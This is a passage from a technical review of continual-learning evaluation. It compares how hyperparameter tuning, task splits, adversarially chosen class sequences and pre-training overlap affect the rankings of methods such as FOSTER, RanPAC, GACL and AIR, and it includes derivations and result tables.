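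FOSTER and MEMO lost their lead over Weight Alignment, an older method, in average accuracy but not in last-task accuracy. By average accuracy, FOSTER led Weight Alignment by 2.5 points on the tuning classes but trailed it by 4.5 on the new ones, and MEMO went from 1.7 points ahead to 1.6 behind. Cha and Cho's claim that the newer methods are inferior is based on average accuracy. By last-task accuracy, FOSTER and MEMO both stayed ahead of Weight Alignment, PODNET and BiC on the new classes, though by only 1.6 to 4.5 points.

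With the original settings, FOSTER led BiC by 21 points. After the same search for settings was run on both methods, the lead fell to 4 points on the same classes and was 3 points on the new ones. PODNET's results show the same pattern. The older methods' original settings were poor for this dataset, so the original comparison overstated the newer methods' advantage, mainly because the two sides were tuned unequally.

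BEEF has no score in this ten-task test because its training broke down with some random seeds, even with the original settings. It did finish when the first task contained half of the classes and five smaller tasks followed. In that setup, it scored 74.7% to DER's 72.2% on the tuning classes, but 75.1% to DER's 75.8% on the new ones.

### The same test with different tuning data

For some of the results, Cha and Cho tested the same methods on the same data using settings tuned on two datasets, one similar to the test data and one different. Any change in a score must therefore come from the settings or from chance. The first group in the table learned 50 CIFAR-100 classes, with 25 in the first task and five in each of the next five. The second group used pre-trained models and learned 100 ImageNet-R classes in ten equal tasks. For both groups, the similar tuning data came from the other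 half of the same dataset. The different data came from ImageNet for the first group and from bird photographs for the second.

| Method | Test data | Tuned on similar data | Tuned on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | CIFAR-100 | 67.98 | 64.76 |
| FOSTER | CIFAR-100 | 66.45 | 65.31 |
| MEMO | CIFAR-100 | 64.64 | 50.58 |
| PODNET | CIFAR-100 | 62.62 | 61.33 |
| Weight Alignment | CIFAR-100 | 61.37 | 56.14 |
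| BiC | CIFAR-100 | 58.22 | 39.65 |
| RanPAC | ImageNet-R | 80.70 | 80.40 |
| EASE | ImageNet-R | 78.33 | 63.36 |
| CODA-Prompt | ImageNet-R | 72.17 | 70.35 |
| L2P | ImageNet-R | 70.35 | 70.11 |
| DualPrompt | ImageNet-R | 69.97 | 68.29 |

MEMO dropped by 14 points, from ahead of PODNET and Weight Alignment to behind both. BiC, a much older method, dropped by almost 19, so recent methods aren't the only ones sensitive to their settings. EASE, which trains a small extra module for each task, went from close behind RanPAC to last place in its group. If researchers could tune on similar data, EASE would look like a strong alternative to RanPAC, and readers wouldn't see how much that depends on the tuning.

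The effect was smaller when the 50 CIFAR-100 classes came in ten equal tasks, where no method lost more than 5.5 points. Tuning on similar data did not always help. On ImageNet images, with half the classes in the first task, Weight Alignment scored 61.5% with settings from CIFAR-100 and 55.7% with settings from other ImageNet classes. Thirty random combinations are a small sample when FOSTER has 13 settings to choose and even DER has eight, so some of these differences are probably due to chance in the search.

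The prompt-based methods scored closer to each other than their publication history suggests. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt were published in that order, and each was reported to improve on its predecessors. When their settings were tuned on bird images and they were tested on all 200 ImageNet-R classes in 20 tasks, L2P scored 69.9%, CODA-Prompt 68.6% and DualPrompt 67.2%. CODA-Prompt kept a clear lead on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard to classify, scoring 51.6% to L2P's 45.1% in ten tasks.

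RanPAC usually came first, but it sometimes failed completely. On 100 bird classes in 20 tasks, with settings tuned on ImageNet-R, it averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 31.5 points over five runs. Four runs near 89% and one near 11% would produce about those figures. RanPAC was among the steadiest methods in the experiments of Lai and colleagues, so a method that is stable across class orders with one group of settings may not be stable with another.

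### What the two-phase protocol still assumes

Under the protocol, the person who tunes the method does not see the test images but does know how many tasks there are and how many classes each contains, because these numbers are the same in both phases. Cha and Cho acknowledge that they did not test varying numbers of tasks or unpredictable class distributions. They argue that some predictability is realistic and that a completely unpredictable test would be too harsh.

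This protocol leaves out the risk that settings tuned on one split will do badly on another, which the experiments on task size suggest is serious. A researcher could tune L2P on ten equal tasks and then meet a stream with 50 classes in the first task and two in each later one. Han and colleagues found that L2P did worse than naive fine-tuning on that kind of stream. MEMO's low score in RealCL may also be partly due to settings that suited a different kind of stream. A stricter version of the protocol would tune on one split and test on another.

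### Searching for hard sequences during the test

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, make the sequence itself unpredictable by building it while the test is running. They start from 22 photographic datasets with 2,043 classes between them. After the models under test have learned a task, the procedure chooses the next one as follows:

1. It assembles candidate tasks from classes that the current models represent in similar ways and will probably confuse.
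2. It groups the candidates by how well each model handles them, and samples from every group to keep some variety.
3. It tries out candidates with a tree search that looks one task ahead, training the models each time.
4. It picks the task with the highest expected value of forgetting minus accuracy on newly learned tasks.

The test still has ten tasks of 20 classes, and no class recurs. The researchers choose each method's settings using only the first three tasks.

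The search used five methods, and Chen and colleagues then ran four others on the resulting sequences. Across all nine, last-task accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences from the same datasets. The drop reflects the choice of classes as well as their order, because the search also selects classes that are hard to tell apart. Joint training on those classes would probably score lower too, but the experiments don't include it.

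The ranking of methods also changed. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, their own sequences, and randomly ordered tasks from datasets that the other tests had not used. Plain replay came last on CIFAR-100 with 67.9%, more than 17 points behind the next method, but fourth on the additional datasets with 79.9%, about a point behind RanPAC. The rank correlation with results on the additional datasets was 0.964 for their own sequences and 0.643 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

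With only seven methods, one misplaced method strongly affects the correlation. Without plain replay, the correlation for CIFAR-100 would be 0.77. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R scores also come from earlier papers, which may have used different settings. There is no comparison with random sequences from the same 22 datasets, so the better prediction could come from more varied images rather than from the search for hard tasks.

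The search also casts doubt on EDGE's assumption that dissimilar tasks are hard for every method. When Chen and colleagues ran it separately for each method, it produced dissimilar tasks for two methods that store no images, but similar tasks for two replay methods, plain replay and CLS-ER. Xu and colleagues found that networks forget a class more when later classes resemble it, which adds to the doubt. A class order that is a fair worst case for one method may therefore be an ordinary case for another.

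## Do frozen pre-trained models depend less on the split?

RanPAC's accuracy hardly changed across 90 class orders, and for some related methods the final classifier cannot depend on the split. These methods keep a pre-trained model frozen and calculate a classifier from sums over the training images, and a sum is the same in any order. However, this would also be true of a model with useless features, so stable scores don't show that a method learns new classes well.

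### Why the order cancels out

A frozen model turns an image into the same list of numbers, its features, whenever the image arrives. SimpleCIL uses only the average of each class's features. After $k$ images of a class, it can update the average $m_k$ with the features $x$ of the next image:

$$m_{k+1} = \frac{k\,m_k + x}{k+1}$$

The result is the plain average of all the class's images, regardless of which tasks they were in or which other classes those tasks included.

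Ridge regression also takes account of how the features vary together. Suppose that each row of a matrix $X$ holds the features of one image, and the matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for the image's class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression finds the weights $W$ that minimize $\|XW-Y\|^2+\gamma\|W\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large weights. The solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \gamma I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

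The data enter this formula only through two products, one of features with features and one of features with labels. Each product is a sum over images, so it is also a sum over tasks:

$$W_k = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} A_t + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} C_t\Big),\qquad A_t = X_t^\top X_t,\quad C_t = X_t^\top Y_t$$

A method can add each task's products to two running totals, delete the images, and still arrive at the joint-training solution.

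*GACL* uses an equivalent update that stores the current weights and the inverse matrix $R_k = (\sum_{t\le k} A_t+\gamma I)^{-1}$:

$$W_k = W_{k-1} + R_k X_k^\top\,(Y_k - X_k W_{k-1})$$

If task $k$ brings new classes, $W_{k-1}$ first gets a column of zeros for each. Multiplying both sides by $R_k^{-1}$, which equals $R_{k-1}^{-1}+A_k$, shows that the update gives the joint solution:

$$R_k^{-1}W_k = R_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1} + A_kW_{k-1} + C_k - A_kW_{k-1} = \sum_{t<k}C_t + C_k$$

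The two terms with $A_kW_{k-1}$ cancel, and $R_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1}$ equals the sum of the earlier $C_t$ by the same argument applied to the previous task. The derivation does not require the classes in task $k$ to be new, so the result also holds when classes recur.

### A two-task example

This example uses three images with two features each and sets $\gamma = 1$. Class A has the images $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and class B has the image $(0,1)$. The first split below puts each class in its own task, and in the second, class A appears again in task 2.

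| | Classes kept apart | Class A recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | both A images | $(1,0)$ from A, and the B image |
| Task 2 | the B image | $(1,1)$ from A |
| $A_1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $A_2$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $A_1+A_2$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ |
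| Weights for A after task 1 | $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ | $(0.5,\ 0)$ |
| Weights for A after task 2 | $(0.625,\ 0.125)$ | $(0.625,\ 0.125)$ |
| Weights for B after task 2 | $(-0.125,\ 0.375)$ | $(-0.125,\ 0.375)$ |

The classifiers differ after task 1 but are identical after task 2. In the first split, task 2 contains no images of A, but adding B still changes A's weights, making exactly the correction that joint training would have made.

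Fang and colleagues checked this numerically for AIR, which uses a weighted form of the same formula. In 130 comparisons on long-tailed and Si-Blurry streams, the weights from task-by-task updates differed from the joint solution by less than one part in ten trillion, and the test predictions were identical.

### Only the final classifier is invariant

One test in *GACL* varies the share of CIFAR-100 classes that each appear in only one task. It compares GACL with SLDA, which uses class averages and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and MVP-R, a prompt-based method that stores 500 images. All three use the same frozen model.

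| Classes that never recur | GACL, last-task | SLDA, last-task | MVP-R, last-task | GACL, average | SLDA, average | MVP-R, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.94 | 67.45 | 60.54 | 50.56 | 53.94 | 50.73 |
| Half | 70.31 | 61.79 | 55.35 | 56.24 | 50.09 | 53.61 |
| All | 69.97 | 63.56 | 53.14 | 77.57 | 67.29 | 68.04 |

GACL's last-task accuracy changed by less than half a point, while its average accuracy changed by 27 points. The ranking of methods by last-task accuracy is the same in every row, but the ranking by average accuracy reverses between the first row and the last. Average accuracy is low when all classes can recur, probably because a few images of nearly every class arrive early, so the tests soon cover classes that the regression has barely been trained on.

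SLDA should be almost as stable as GACL, because the averages and covariances it uses also accumulate. It was that stable in Fang and colleagues' Si-Blurry experiments, where its standard error over six streams was 0.01 points. Its standard error in *GACL*'s main comparison was 3.81 points, so the instability there probably came from the implementation or the settings.

### Where the invariance breaks

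Freezing the pre-trained model does not by itself prevent a loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained an ordinary output layer by gradient descent on top of a frozen model, and it ended a CIFAR-100 Si-Blurry stream with 23.07% accuracy because the output layer forgot earlier classes. CLARE's encoder is also frozen, but the method lost accuracy in SemiRealCL because its classifier depends on which images are in the memory.

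An exact formula can also have the standard benchmark's assumptions built into it. GACL's predecessor, ACIL, assumes that classes never return, so its update has no term for new labels of old classes. GACL adds this term, and removing it lowered last-task accuracy on a CIFAR-100 Si-Blurry stream from 70.31% to 47.30%. The losses on ImageNet-R and Tiny-ImageNet were under three points.

Other methods adapt the pre-trained model to the first task and then freeze it, which makes every later feature depend on what that task contained. APER does this, and it lost about two points in RealCL. Fang and colleagues' long-tailed streams show the dependence more clearly, because the first task can hold either the rarest or the most common classes. These are last-task accuracies:

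| Method | CIFAR-100, rare first | CIFAR-100, common first | ImageNet-R, rare first | ImageNet-R, common first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 74.57 | 74.57 | 57.18 | 57.18 |
| APER | 74.56 | 75.25 | 57.18 | 62.11 |
| GACL | 63.16 | 63.16 | 53.80 | 53.80 |
| RanPAC | 63.11 | 68.36 | 55.02 | 63.92 |
| AIR | 78.65 | 78.65 | 64.87 | 64.87 |

On ImageNet-R, APER scored almost five points higher than SimpleCIL when the most common classes came first, but the same when the rarest came first, so adapting to a handful of images gained nothing. RanPAC uses the same kind of regression as GACL, but its score varied by nearly nine points across class orders, probably because it also tunes its model on the first task. RanPAC's scores varied little with class order on balanced data, but this doesn't hold on uneven data, where the first task can contain many images or very few.

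Prompt-based methods keep training during the stream, so different splits may produce different final models. Kang and colleagues attribute these methods' difficulties on Si-Blurry streams to prompts that start from random values and train on each image only once, and to an output layer that overwrites what it learned about old classes. Their method, MISA, trains the prompts on the pre-training data before the stream begins, and during the stream it masks the outputs of classes absent from the current batch.

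Much of the accuracy comes from masking. SinglePrompt, the method proposed in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, uses the same mask and one set of prompts for all images. Without the mask, its last-task accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 87.53% to 51.81%. With the mask, the final score barely depended on the split, changing only from 88.15% to 86.89% as the share of classes that never recur rose from 0% to 100%. Accuracy during the stream rose from 83.26% to 89.63%. Even at 100%, the split is not equal, because the tasks differ in size.

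### Imbalance still distorts the sums

A sum that is the same in any order still depends on how many images each class has. The regression minimizes the total squared error over all images, so a class with 500 images contributes 500 times its average error. Minimizing the total therefore reduces small errors on that class even if this leaves large errors on a class with one image.

AIR gives each image of class $y$ the weight

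$$\pi_y = \frac{N}{C\,N_y}$$

where $N$ is the number of images so far, $C$ the number of classes and $N_y$ the number of images of class $y$. Every class then has the same total weight, $N/C$. If all classes are the same size, every weight is 1 and the formula is the unweighted one.

In the two-task example, AIR gives each A image a weight of 0.75 and the B image a weight of 1.5. For a new image with features $(1,2)$, the unweighted classifier's scores are 0.875 for A and 0.625 for B, so it assigns the image to A, the larger class. With AIR's weights, the scores are about 0.77 and 0.84, so it assigns the image to B, which also has the nearer class average.

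On the long-tailed CIFAR-100 streams, the weights helped rare classes far more than they hurt common ones:

| Classes | GACL | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest third | 28.27 | 65.20 |
| Middle third | 71.74 | 85.97 |
| Most common third | 90.69 | 85.82 |

Overall last-task accuracy was about 15 points higher with AIR than with GACL when each method used its own setting. Fang and colleagues also report a 35-point gap when both use the same penalty, but they chose that penalty for AIR and it works poorly for GACL, so the 15-point gap is the fairer estimate. Adding the weights to ACIL raised accuracy by 10.6 points when both versions used the same, much smaller penalty.

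As with CLARE, a fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. When the rare classes came first, AIR's accuracy on old classes fell by 6.35 points after those classes first appeared, even though its running totals had lost no information.

AIR needs much more memory when classes can return in later tasks. It has to rescale a class's earlier contribution each time the class returns, so it must keep a separate matrix for every class. If classes never return, each class's weight relative to the others is settled after one task, and one matrix can hold the total for all classes. For the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, the separate matrices take 50 GiB at the size used in the main experiments. The smallest version needs only 0.2 GiB, but its last-task accuracy is 63.43% instead of 71.85%. Storing the frozen model's 768 output features for each of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images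 would take less than 0.1 GiB, so the reason to use the matrices is privacy, since they don't keep a record of each image.

### Results on Si-Blurry streams

Fang and colleagues compare 16 methods in their 2026 revision, using Si-Blurry streams with the usual settings and five tasks. All the methods start from the same pre-trained model. The second column shows the area under the accuracy curve, and the other results are measured at the end of the stream. ER, or plain replay, stores 250 to 1,000 images depending on the dataset.

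| Method | CIFAR-100, during stream | CIFAR-100, final | CIFAR-100, final macro F1 | ImageNet-R, final | CORe50, final | CUB-200, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 85.78 | 88.19 | 88.06 | 71.85 | 95.85 | 88.51 |
| GACL | 73.67 | 88.18 | 88.05 | 72.13 | 95.82 | 88.68 |
| SLDA | 82.36 | 86.53 | 86.78 | 67.91 | 94.75 | 87.23 |
| SinglePrompt | 86.27 | 86.39 | 86.22 | 76.31 | 74.56 | 76.21 |
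| MISA | 79.58 | 82.86 | 82.44 | 65.26 | 74.46 | 59.63 |
| ER | 73.24 | 71.02 | 71.55 | 55.63 | 82.22 | 75.68 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 63.92 | 62.62 | 60.95 | 47.68 | 50.79 | 32.72 |

AIR has the best overall score in the comparison, but its advantage over GACL comes entirely from the middle of the stream. At that point, some classes have hundreds of images and others only a few, and AIR's weights add 12 points on CIFAR-100. By the end, every CIFAR-100 class has had the same number of images, so AIR's weights are all about 1 and the two methods are practically the same. Averaged over the four datasets, last-task accuracy is 86.2% for GACL and 86.1% for AIR.

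Accuracy and macro F1 give similar results on these streams. On CIFAR-100 they differ by less than a point for every method in the table except naive fine-tuning, and averaged over all datasets and test times, the top four methods are the same and in the same order by both metrics. The metrics differ more on long-tailed streams, where AIR narrowly leads by accuracy but PODNET with Liu and colleagues' two-stage correction leads by macro F1. Among the methods that store no images, APART, which routes images through small adapter modules, drops from second by accuracy to fifth by macro F1.

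In *Online Prototypes and Class-Wise Hypergradients for Online Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran five prompt-based methods on both equal splits and Si-Blurry streams, so the methods' rankings on the two can be compared. They also tested versions that use running class averages as extra training examples for the output layer. The table shows CIFAR-100 results at the middle of three learning rates. The scores are average accuracy, so they can safely be compared only within a column.

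| Method | Equal split | Si-Blurry | Equal split, with class averages | Si-Blurry, with class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvPrompt | 85.76 | 48.18 | 90.41 | 51.65 |
| CODA-Prompt | 81.69 | 77.23 | 86.16 | 84.00 |
| L2P | 78.18 | 71.45 | 85.73 | 82.05 |
| DualPrompt | 77.36 | 72.03 | 85.35 | 82.15 |
| MVP | 57.63 | 60.96 | 85.61 | 82.52 |

ConvPrompt went from first to last, as it did on ImageNet-R and CUB-200. The other four kept nearly the same order. ConvPrompt adds new prompts for each task, which may suit clean task boundaries, but DualPrompt also assigns prompts to tasks and did not collapse. Michel and colleagues had to adapt ConvPrompt and the three methods below it to online training, and the adaptation may have caused part of the failure.

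Class averages brought those other four methods within a point of each other on the equal split and within two points on Si-Blurry. Without them, MVP trailed CODA-Prompt by 24 points on the equal split. Most of that gap seems to have come from the output layer, which class averages can stabilize.

### What the model already knew

Order-invariance is a property of the formula, so a ridge classifier on top of an untrained network with random weights would also have the same final accuracy under every split, though that accuracy would be low. The features determine how high the accuracy is, and they come from pre-training.

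Pre-training may already have covered the benchmark's classes. Fang and colleagues' model was pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes all 200 ImageNet-R classes, so it had learned from labelled photographs of every class before the stream began. The model then only has to attach labels to groups of images it can already separate, which is easier than learning to distinguish new kinds of object.

To test the effect of this overlap, Kang and colleagues used a model pre-trained without 389 ImageNet classes similar to those in CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows last-task accuracy on Si-Blurry streams for this model and the usual one, both without stored images.

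| Method | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, restricted | Tiny-ImageNet, usual | Tiny-ImageNet, restricted | ImageNet-R, usual | ImageNet-R, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 80.98 | 53.8 | 74.84 | 47.4 | 43.92 | 35.9 |
| MVP | 62.59 | 35.5 | 52.78 | 26.8 | 31.96 | 24.2 |
| DualPrompt | 56.82 | 42.7 | 48.72 | 31.2 | 29.24 | 26.7 |
| EWC | 52.83 | 29.4 | 31.04 | 23.3 | 20.72 | 19.9 |

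MISA lost 27 points on each of the two datasets whose classes were removed, compared with 8 on ImageNet-R. MVP and DualPrompt also swapped places on all three datasets, whereas changing only the split did not reverse their order in Michel and colleagues' comparison. The restricted model was pre-trained on only 611 classes, so some of the loss may come from generally weaker features. A fair control would remove 389 classes unrelated to the benchmarks.

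GACL shows that invariance to the split is separate from overlap between the pre-training and benchmark classes. Last-task accuracy was almost identical across streams both in its own experiments, at about 70% with a model pre-trained on 611 classes, and in Fang and colleagues' experiments, at 88% with a larger model and the usual pre-training.

Kang and colleagues also used the restricted model on microscope images of colorectal tissue, which have little in common with ImageNet photographs. MISA finished at 61.8% and DualPrompt at 49.4%, both with standard deviations of more than seven points across streams. The split still made a considerable difference for these methods when the images were unfamiliar.
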